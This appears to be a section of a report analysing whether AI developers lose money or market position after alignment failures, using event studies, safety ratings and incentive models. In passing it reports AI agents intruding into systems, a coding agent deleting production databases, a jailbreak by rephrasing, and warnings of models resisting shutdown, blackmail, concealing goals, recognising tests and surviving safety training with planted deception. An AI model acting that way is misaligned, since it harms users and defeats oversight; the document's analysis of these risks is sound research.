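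The sample was 167 incidents at 73 companies between 2012 and 2022, filtered from more than 100,000 news headlines. The average loss over three days was between 0.74% and 0.89%, depending on the method. One version of the analysis covered 126 incidents at 48 companies and found an average loss of 0.84%. Its test statistic was beyond the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance before the corrections, but well short of it afterward.

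| Test | Statistic |
|---|---|
| No correction | −2.58 |
| Corrected for correlation between companies | −2.10 |
| Corrected for correlation and for greater variation around incidents | −1.23 |

The first correction deals with shares that move together. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later version that has not been through peer review, point out that companies suffering cyberattacks tend to resemble each other, and that an attack may affect the whole market. Forty-eight such companies then provide less information than 48 unrelated ones. The correction multiplies the uncertainty by:

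√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of companies and r is the average correlation between their unexplained returns. Here r was only 0.012, which looks negligible. But with 48 companies it increases the uncertainty by about a quarter, and with 500 it would more than double it.

The second correction matters more here. An ordinary test compares the share's move on the day of the event with its variation in normal times. But shares often move more than usual on big news, some rising and others falling, which statisticians call event-induced variance. If a share normally varies by 1.5% a day but by 3% on the day of an attack, the ordinary test statistic is twice as large as it should be.

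The correction for correlation may be too strict for incidents spread over nine years, since two companies' returns in different months are unlikely to be correlated. Without it, the final statistic would be about −1.5, which is still not significant. But this doesn't show that cyberattacks cost nothing, because the corrected figures are compatible with anything from an average loss of roughly 2.2% to a gain of 0.5%.

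Data breaches stood out, with an average loss of about 1.3%. They often expose customers' information, so this fits the theory that companies suffer losses when they wrong the people they trade with. However, Celeny and colleagues compared ten types of incident, so about one result would be expected to be significant at the 10% level by chance alone. The result for data breaches was significant at the 10% or 5% level, depending on the method, so it could be due to chance.

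*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) is a larger study with a more definite answer. It examined 776 attacks on companies listed in the United States over the same years and found an average loss of $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Celeny and colleagues put the total loss in their sample at $277 billion, or about $1.7 billion for each of 167 incidents. That average is nearly three times the larger study's three-day figure, although both studies cover similar events in the same period.

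Average losses in dollars depend heavily on how many giant companies are in the sample. If nine companies worth $5 billion each and one worth $1 trillion all lose 1%, the average loss is about $1 billion, although nine of the ten lost $50 million. Data breaches show a similar gap, with an average loss of $1.9 billion and a median (the middle value) of $105 million. Such an average would be a poor forecast for both a typical company and a giant like Alphabet.

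Publicity can distort an average too. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found larger losses when influential outlets such as CNN or the Financial Times reported an attack. The coverage may have frightened investors, but editors also choose the most serious attacks to cover. First attacks cost more than repeated ones, which suggests that a study of each developer's first scandal would overstate the cost of the next one.

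The main obstacle to studying alignment failures at listed developers is the small number of cases. Suppose the true average loss is 1% over three days, and a developer's shares have an unexplained variation of 1.5% a day. It would take about 26 separate failures for an average loss of that size to reach statistical significance, or about 104 if the failures themselves doubled the variation. Song and colleagues found 120 cases by counting every type of AI service failure. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have had far fewer serious alignment failures with a clear date and no competing news, and most of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's happened when those companies had no listed shares.

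## Do less cautious developers pay more?

The available figures don't show that careless AI developers do worse in business than careful ones, and no known failure has clearly changed the ranking of the leading developers. Anthropic, which has the best safety rating, increased its revenue more than tenfold in a year, but Mistral, a French developer with the worst rating, has also grown very fast. Half a dozen companies are too few for a reliable comparison, and they differ in other ways that affect sales more. Caution can also lose a company business, as it did in 2026 when the US government stopped using Anthropic's models because the company restricted their military use.

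### What the safety ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the July edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

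Most of the indicators concern a company's policies, and only four are scores on tests of how models respond. All four are in the "current harms" area, which makes up a sixth of the overall score and also covers matters such as privacy, watermarks and military work. A company that improved by a full letter grade in that area would gain only 0.17 points overall. Companies also get credit for signing voluntary codes, publishing their models' instructions and answering the institute's survey. Meta ranks fourth overall, but its D- for current harms is worse than the C- of Z.ai and Alibaba, two Chinese developers that rank below it.

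The experts based their grades on evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic disclosed its own models' intrusions. The grades therefore don't reflect the year's most serious agent incidents.

The institute relies mainly on what companies publish, and acknowledges that it can't verify their claims or easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. Mistral, which did not answer the survey, told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets people download and modify its models, so it can't monitor their use as closely as a closed developer can. It could still publish a full safety plan, which is the institute's first recommendation to it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores don't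 certify how safely individual models perform in use.

### Ratings, revenue and value

The table covers six of the nine developers. Where possible, it uses company valuations from around the time of the rating, so Anthropic's later stock-market listing does not affect the comparison.

| Developer | Safety grade, July 2026 | Revenue or run rate | Value | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | $65 billion run rate, July 2026 | $965 billion, May 2026 | Revenue up 13-fold, first nine months of 2026 against 2025 |
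| OpenAI | C (2.28) | About $40 billion run rate, August 2026 | $852 billion, March 2026 | Run rate about doubled from the end of 2025 to August 2026 |
| Google | C (2.01) | About $400 billion in 2025 (all of Alphabet) | $3.66 trillion, March 2026 | Revenue up about 15% in 2025 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | About $200 billion in 2025 | Over $1 trillion, spring 2026 | Revenue up about 22% in 2025 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Now part of SpaceX's | $250 billion, February 2026 | Value about doubled from March 2025 |
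| Mistral | F (0.33) | Over $400 million run rate, February 2026 | €11.7 billion, September 2025 | Run rate up about 20-fold in a year |

Anthropic's run rate and value come from Hindustan Times. Its growth comes from the prospectus revenue figures reported in Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. OpenAI's run rate is the least certain figure. By late September, Axios was reporting from unnamed sources that it was close to $70 billion. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their revenue is a poor measure of demand for their AI models. Mistral's chief executive gave its run rate to the Financial Times.

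Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, and d is the difference between a company's places in the two rankings. A result of 1 means that the rankings are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. By value, the order is Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. The first four are each two places away from their safety rank, and the last two match it exactly. The squared differences add up to 16, so:

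ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) ÷ (6 × 35) ≈ 0.54

With only six companies, a coefficient at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so the apparent moderate link between safety and value is not statistically significant. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the coefficient must reach about 0.89 in either direction. Only 24 of the 720 possible orders of six companies, or 3.3%, give a result that strong. The next lower possible value, 0.83, is too weak because 5.8% of the orders reach it.

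Leaving out one company also changes the result a lot. The calculation below uses the doubling of xAI's value as its growth and ignores differences in time period.

| Safety rank compared with | All six companies | Without Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Growth | −0.09 | 0.60 |

With five companies, only a perfect match would be statistically significant. Mistral raises the correlation between safety and value because it is small and has the lowest rating, but it lowers the correlation between safety and growth because its run rate started from about $20 million. SpaceX, including xAI, was worth about $1.77 trillion at its June offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Using that figure instead of the price of xAI alone would cut the correlation between safety and value to about 0.1.

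Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that safety pays, because successful companies can afford more testers, outside reviews and detailed reports. Changes within one company are a little more informative, since its owner and customers stay roughly the same. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the winter 2025 edition to C in July while its run rate was rising steeply. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. In the same half-year, xAI raised $20 billion and SpaceX bought it. A worse rating didn't prevent either company from growing or raising money.

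### Why Anthropic grew so fast

Anthropic is the main example for people who think caution pays. It leads five of the index's six areas, and its revenue rose to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from $2.5 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened 34% above the offer price on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. That value includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' options. At the opening price, the existing shares alone were worth about $1.5 trillion, which is the fairer figure to compare with Alphabet's market value.

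The investment site inter.capital argues that Anthropic's governance and published safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, where buyers check how a supplier runs its business. This is plausible because banks have to justify their suppliers to regulators, and a documented safety process makes that easier. But the site doesn't compare these buyers with those who chose another developer, and it lists Claude's coding ability as the first reason for Anthropic's success.

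Several of Anthropic's other advantages would have brought in sales regardless of its safety record. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* credited the company's lead in June largely to its early focus on business customers. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer said Claude had a solid business following but was "just not competitive" with consumers. When business spending on AI surges, a company that sells mainly to businesses benefits, while one that relies on free users may see little new revenue.

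Distribution also matters. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September came through its cloud partners. A business that already buys computing from Amazon or Google can add Claude without finding a new supplier. Amazon and Google also gain from Anthropic's success because they own stakes in it, each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Wealthy backers can help a developer survive a setback whether or not it is careful, as Musk's other businesses helped xAI.

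A careful developer can lose customers over price. Axios reported in June that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models. If they leave Anthropic for a less cautious competitor to save money, their departure isn't evidence of how they value safety.

Model quality probably explains more of the short-term changes than any of these. The Tech Portal's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue rose about 140% from the first quarter to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blames the slowdown mainly on models that users disliked and on strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and claims that demand dips in summer.

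The slowdown probably wasn't a penalty for misalignment, even though it began in the same quarter that Anthropic disclosed its models' intrusions. OpenAI had more incidents, with more publicity, and its run rate reportedly jumped in those months. Customers leaving Anthropic over escaped agents would have had little reason to choose OpenAI.

In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges. Anthropic's fastest growth of the year followed. Few customers would have followed the details of such a policy, so the change probably didn't win Anthropic business, but it evidently didn't cost it much either.

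### What business buyers say they want

In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 people who choose technology for American companies. When asked what motivates a move to a new language model, 46% mentioned security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% additional capabilities. The two-point lead over price doesn't prove that safety matters most.

The four answers are too close to rank with confidence, since the sampling error for each is about four percentage points. The first answer also combines two concerns. A buyer may worry about a supplier leaking its customer records but not care whether the model flatters people. Menlo is also a major investor in Anthropic, which markets itself on safety. The same conflict of interest affects inter.capital's figures for software development, which put Claude at 42% to 54% of business use and OpenAI at roughly 21%. The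 site calls its survey data independent, but the figures match ones that Menlo published in 2025.

Buyers can also say in a survey that safety matters without having to spend anything on it. A choice experiment would be better evidence. Researchers could show buyers pairs of models that differ in price, accuracy and incident record, and estimate from their choices how much more they would pay for a clean record. The participants would need to be people who manage real budgets, because students imagining a purchase don't have to justify a higher price to a finance director.

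Reliability may worry businesses more than alignment. In a Zapier poll of 500 American executives, cited by ITPro, 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Zapier sells software that connects companies to many AI services, so it benefits from this fear. A business that uses several suppliers to guard against shutdowns can also leave one of them more easily after a scandal. If more buyers do this, future failures could cost developers more than past ones have.

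### The Pentagon's penalty for restrictions on use

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is the best evidence that a developer can lose business by being cautious. The company had supplied the military since June 2024, but in February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, objecting in particular to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. In early March the Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let it keep the company's products out of its contractors' work.

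The Pentagon relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each decision in a separate court.

| Date in 2026 | Development |
|---|---|
| August | A federal court in California rules for Anthropic on the first designation and finds that the government retaliated against it for speaking out |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
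| 18 November | The government asks the full appeals court not to rehear the case |

The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's argument that Claude might be unreliable in combat. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had called a possible military operation a breach of its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority held that the law does not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge disagreed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court gave weight to Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates. Every developer has that ability with the models it runs, so the government could use the same reasoning against other developers.

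The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 that court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on, but they show that Anthropic has a realistic chance.

This was a penalty for restrictions on use, not for an alignment failure. When Claude refuses what Anthropic meant it to refuse, it is working as intended. The Pentagon saw the refusals as a defect because it wanted a product without those limits. In January, at the height of the scandal over sexualised images, it had announced that Grok would join its networks. Within two months, then, one large customer welcomed a developer with one of the lowest ratings and banned the one with the highest. But politics influenced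 both decisions, so they are a poor guide to what other customers would do.

The direct loss of revenue was probably small. Anthropic's Pentagon award was worth at most $200 million, or 0.6% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of customers were unaffected, because the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He had an interest in reassuring them. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other models.

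Losing business from contractors and civilian agencies could cost Anthropic more than losing the award itself. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of possible "material revenue losses" but gave no figure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also told investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Yet the second quarter, the first full one after the ban, had the fastest known growth of the year, so any lost sales were small compared with new ones.

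Some consumers took Anthropic's side. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps at the end of February. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day after OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Both measures cover only a few days. A burst of downloads can put an app at the top of the chart even if it has far fewer users than its competitors, and a large percentage rise in deletions may start from a low number. Three months later, Emarketer's analyst still considered Claude uncompetitive in the consumer market. The protest probably won Anthropic some loyal users without changing which company led that market.

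### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic's second clash with the government was closer to a penalty for a failure. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not separate foreign nationals from other users in time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

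According to media reports that Roytburg describes, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to reveal software weaknesses by rephrasing a question. If so, the model gave out information that Anthropic meant it to withhold, so this was at least partly an alignment failure. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would reveal the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal in any model that can write secure code.

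If Anthropic was right, it was punished for a weakness its competitors shared, perhaps because its models were more capable or because officials were already hostile to it. The Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, so hostility can't be the whole explanation. The order suggests that a developer's relations with the government and the power of its models may affect the penalty as much as its caution does.

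### Did Google have more to lose than a start-up?

Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but did not open it to the general public. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI division, replied that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to CNBC.

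Dean may not have given Google's whole reason for waiting. A chatbot's answer cost more to produce than a page of search results and left less room for advertisements, so Google had commercial reasons to wait even if the chatbot behaved perfectly. Dean also gave his reason after ChatGPT had become popular, when Google needed to explain why it was late.

The events of that winter partly support him. Meta withdrew Galactica for inventing scientific papers, while ChatGPT, which also invented facts and references, became a success. People may have expected more of Meta, although it had also invited stricter judgement by presenting Galactica as a tool for science. Alphabet lost $100 billion after Bard's telescope error, but OpenAI could not have lost as much because it was worth far less than that at the time.

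Microsoft is a counterexample. It was as well established as Google, but Bing Chat's threats had no clear effect on its share price, probably because Microsoft had little search business to lose. A company's age or size therefore matters less than how much of its existing business depends on people trusting the product.

Measuring losses in percentages changes the comparison further. Song and colleagues found that AI failures reduce small companies' value by a larger percentage than large companies'. If a failure cost Alphabet 1% of its $3.66 trillion value and xAI 5% of its $250 billion, Alphabet would lose about $37 billion and xAI $12.5 billion, but xAI's owners would lose a share of their investment five times as large. Dean's argument therefore holds for the total dollars at stake, but it doesn't follow that a start-up's owners care less about a scandal.

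By 2026 the former start-ups OpenAI and Anthropic also had a great deal to lose from a scandal, but growth did not consistently make them more cautious. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and on the day of Anthropic's listing Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But both companies had weakened their pledges to pause as they grew. Growth had also given them more to lose by falling behind.

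### Has any failure changed the order?

The order of the leading developers changed in 2026, but failures don't explain the timing. Axios already placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in early June, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reportedly grew fast enough to catch up in August and September, when news about its agents was at its worst. Customers seem to have responded to model quality instead, which is also how thezvi explains Anthropic's weaker third quarter.

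Earlier failures didn't change the companies' ranking either. Bing was already far behind Google when its chatbot threatened users. Alphabet recovered from the Gemini image failure within a month. OpenAI's chatbot remained the most widely used after an update made it flatter users, and xAI was already behind the leaders when Grok praised Hitler.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely exception. Thezvi judged in the autumn that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI's next releases. If Astra would have been better, OpenAI lost the technical lead for weeks or months because the model tended to exceed its authority. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about a week before the news that OpenAI had shelved Astra, so Anthropic might have led anyway. Anthropic's fourth-quarter sales will give the first indication of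 whether many customers switched to the better model.

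## Do these costs give companies enough reason to improve alignment?

AI developers have good commercial reasons to fix misbehaviour that disrupts their customers' work. They have weaker reasons to prevent failures that mainly hurt other people, or to search for faults that nobody has noticed. Courts and insurers could strengthen those reasons. But in late 2026, liability for most AI harms was still unsettled, and the largest developers could get far less insurance than they wanted.

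### The case that buyers will pay for alignment

A company that uses an AI agent to pay its invoices wants the agent to follow instructions and leave everything else alone. The agent saves little work if employees have to watch it all day. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. Accidents like this give customers a reason to pay more for an agent that stays within its limits.

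Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so his company's commercial success follows from its work on safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic similarly told investors that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. Wang and Soni (2026) quoted that line in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, a month before the company published its prospectus.

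But Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It called the work "resource-intensive" and said that it draws on the same limited funds as computing power and expensive staff. It said that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), it also warned that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. Lawyers write such documents to avoid promising too much, but a company would have less to warn about if it were sure its customers would repay the cost of safety.

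In one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. Nobody knows the right share, and some safety work needs people more than computers, so this figure doesn't show that Anthropic puts too little into safety. The blogger thezvi thinks the company understated to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. If so, its prospectus is a poor guide to its plans.

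Customers can only reward behaviour they notice and care about. Many users like a chatbot that flatters them, and a business can't easily check how an agent will behave in new situations.

### How competition can leave safety underfunded

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies have the usual reasons to make safe products, but that these reasons are weaker than in other industries. They accept that buyers avoid products they know to be unsafe and that courts and regulators can punish the makers. But buyers can't inspect a complex model, just as they can't judge the software in an aircraft. The developer may not know the risk either, and if it is overconfident it will spend too little on safety. Many of the people AI harms are third parties, and studies of financial companies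 suggest that harming third parties costs a company little beyond the legal penalty. A disaster could also cost more than the developer can pay, so it would have no financial reason to care about the rest.

Competition can reduce safety spending further. Suppose several developers are building similar systems, and the first to finish will earn the most. One shortens its safety tests to get ahead. The others must then shorten their own tests or fall behind. If they all shorten their tests, they finish in much the same order as before, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that they all tested properly, but each expects to lose by doing so alone.

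The argument depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that this may often outweigh the advantage of being first. There is evidence for both views in the AI industry. OpenAI's early start made ChatGPT the most widely used chatbot, but Anthropic, whose chatbot came later, had the higher revenue run rate in summer 2026.

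Like AI companies, drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to cut safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made an unsafe drug very expensive for its maker. If so, governments could protect safety by making failures more expensive, without ending competition. Askell and colleagues also assumed that companies care only about profit, which they considered a worst case and not a realistic description. Founders and employees often care about the harm their products do, which may partly explain why OpenAI paused its training in 2026.

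Several people made similar arguments about competition that year. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu said that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that its models' abilities could outpace safety. Wang and Soni cite analysts and experts who said no leading developer would slow down if that gave competitors an advantage. Amodei published an essay in September calling for a more measured pace at the frontier of AI, and Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later. Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company could sincerely want a slower race and still act this way, because if it slowed down alone, it would lose customers without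 stopping anyone else.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company has a 10% chance each year of a serious alignment failure, and a safety measure costing $200 million a year would cut that chance to 5%. A failure would cost the company $1 billion and other people $10 billion. The expected gain from the measure is the reduction in the chance of failure multiplied by the loss avoided:

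company's gain = 5% × $1 billion = $50 million a year

society's gain = 5% × ($1 billion + $10 billion) = $550 million a year

The measure's benefit to society is nearly three times its cost, but the company's share of that benefit is only a quarter of the cost. A company that cares only about profit therefore declines it. The company's own loss would have to reach $4 billion for the measure to pay for itself.

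| Situation | Company's loss if others trace the failure to it | Chance that they do | Company's expected gain | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 billion | 100% | $50 million | No |
| Courts make it pay half of other people's losses | $6 billion | 100% | $300 million | Yes |
| The same, but victims often can't find the cause | $6 billion | 50% | $150 million | No |
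| No liability, but many more customers leave | $5 billion | 100% | $250 million | Yes |
| Courts make it pay everything, but it is worth only $3 billion | $3 billion | 100% | $150 million | No |

Liability can change a company's decision even if it doesn't cover all the harm, but only if victims can usually find out who caused that harm. Courts could make up for undetected failures by awarding more than the actual harm in the cases they do see, which is one argument for punitive damages. The limit on what a company can pay matters much less for the leading developers than it once did. Anthropic is now so valuable that only an enormous disaster would cost more than it could pay, though a small start-up would reach its limit much sooner.

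The table leaves out a benefit in Amodei's argument, the extra profit from customers who prefer a better-behaved model. If that profit reached $150 million a year, the company would break even on the measure with no change in the law.

Competition can instead discourage companies from improving alignment. Suppose a failure would cost the company $5 billion, which makes the measure worth $250 million to it. If the extra testing delays a launch and the company loses $100 million of profit to a competitor, the measure's total cost rises from $200 million to $300 million, and the company declines it. A rule requiring both companies to run the tests could leave each $50 million better off, because neither would profit from the other's delay.

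Whether the measure is worth paying for also depends on how long it lasts. If the company could pay the $200 million once and be safer for more than four years, even the original gain of $50 million a year would cover it. But developers often replace their models within months, and a repair to one model may not carry over to the next.

### Faults that nobody sees

A failure damages a developer's reputation only if people find out about it, so the developer can protect itself either by removing the cause of a bad behaviour or by suppressing the behaviour, which is often quicker. Microsoft first dealt with Bing Chat's threats by ending conversations before threats were likely. Developers may also hide a fault by accident. When they train a model until a bad answer stops appearing in their tests, they can't easily tell whether they have removed the tendency behind it.

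In 2023, Evan Hubinger at Anthropic planned to make a version of Claude deceptive on purpose and see whether ordinary training would remove the deception. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a meeting where his colleague Jared Kaplan suggested that training might remove simple deception because deception is inefficient. Hubinger agreed this was possible, but said such a result might only mean the team hadn't tried hard enough to create deception. In January 2024, his team reported that misbehaviour it had planted in models had survived standard safety training. This shows that training can fail to remove a hidden fault, but because the researchers planted the fault, it doesn't show how often ordinary models have one.

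By 2026 Anthropic was warning investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", according to Nolan. It also said a model may recognise when the company is testing it, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

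Developers have some reason to look for hidden faults, because a fault that surfaces after release can be expensive. Anthropic told investors that it might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Public failures can also lead a company to search more widely, as OpenAI did during its September pause, but that came after months of bad publicity. A developer that has had no scandal has less reason to stop work and search.

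### The cost of looking and telling

A developer that searches its records carefully will find more failures than one that doesn't, and may look worse as a result. In its lawsuit, for example, California uses OpenAI's own reports against the company. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

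These costs can discourage disclosure. Suppose a developer finds a fault that has a 20% chance of becoming public even if the developer says nothing. Exposure would cost it $1 billion, so silence has an expected cost of $200 million. Announcing the fault would cost $300 million for certain, so the developer keeps quiet. Announcing would be cheaper than silence if the chance of exposure were 40%, which would raise the expected cost of silence to $400 million, or if regulators treated honest developers leniently enough to bring the cost of announcing below $200 million. Australia's plan to protect companies that report promptly would lower the cost of announcing.

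Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies seldom report incidents themselves. Fear of bad publicity could explain this, but in many cases the press may have found the story first, or the company may not have known about the incident.

Staying silent about a failure can also hurt a company more than disclosing it. Much of the anger over the Medicare intrusion was about OpenAI's delay in telling the government. Anthropic disclosed its own models' intrusions in July 2026 and suffered no clear commercial damage, but OpenAI's larger scandal had broken nine days earlier and may have drawn attention away from Anthropic's disclosure.

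### When one developer's failure hurts the others

In 2002, King, Lenox and Barnett called an industry's shared reputation a "reputation commons", which any one company can damage. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), explain two ways it can arise. The public may be unable to tell careful companies from careless ones, so it judges them all by the worst news. Regulators may also find it easier to impose one rule on every company. For example, the American government couldn't establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up.

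Barnett and King tested the idea using 92 accidents at chemical companies. They measured how the share prices of other companies in the same line of business moved in the five days after each accident.

| Period | Average effect on other companies' shares |
|---|---|
| Before the Bhopal disaster of December 1984 | −0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care | −1.1% |
| After the start of Responsible Care in late 1989 | Negligible |

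A gas leak from an American company's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the years that followed, an ordinary accident cost competitors almost as much as the 1.4% that the responsible company lost on average over the whole study. Competitors' losses later shrank. This could be due to Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme run by the industry's American trade association, or to fading memories of Bhopal. But Barnett and King found that competitors lost less specifically when the accident was at a member of the programme. They suggest that openness helped, and quote a city official who trusted a local plant more after touring it. The figure for the years before Bhopal is less reliable, because only about 4% of the observations come from that period.

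A programme like this may protect an industry's reputation without making it safer. Barnett and King note that researchers had found no evidence that several well-known programmes limited their members' harmful practices. American antitrust law also restricts how far an industry body can control or punish its members.

Anthropic told investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Australia's planned rules are an example of such regulation. Anthropic also warned that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit.

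Sharing a reputation weakens each company's reason to be careful. If competitors in the invented example bore $4 billion of the $10 billion that a failure costs other people, they and the company would together gain $250 million a year from the $200 million safety measure. They would all benefit if they split the cost. But the company alone would still gain only $50 million, so it won't adopt the measure unless the others contribute or agree to adopt it too.

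*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, based on a case study of European chlorine producers, argues that an industry's reputation increasingly depends on its weakest member. A careful developer may then gain more by getting a careless one to improve than by improving further itself. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Ory and Yu, 2016) uses a mathematical model to show that a shared reputation tempts companies to rely on each other's efforts, but can strengthen their incentives to make an effort themselves in some circumstances, such as when the group starts with a poor reputation and the main concern is quality control. The model describes companies that share a brand name, whereas AI developers sell under their own names, so a careful one can keep more of the credit for its own behaviour.

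### What Anthropic's warnings do and don't measure

Anthropic published a prospectus on 26 October 2026 with 93 pages of risk factors. The company warned that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" (quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). It listed attempts to resist shutdown, manipulate information and do something "resembling blackmail". It also said that its models now write much of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore introduce faults into later models or undermine the work meant to find them.

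These warnings, like those in SpaceX's filing, are legal disclosures, and the company doesn't have to say how likely each event is or how much it would cost. The length of the risk section also doesn't measure danger. SpaceX used only 38 pages for its risk factors, although it owns xAI, which has a much worse safety rating than Anthropic. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

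The document also leaves out most of the $10 billion in the invented example. As Chakravorti argues, a prospectus describes only what AI could cost the company's shareholders. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second statement on the risks to the public.

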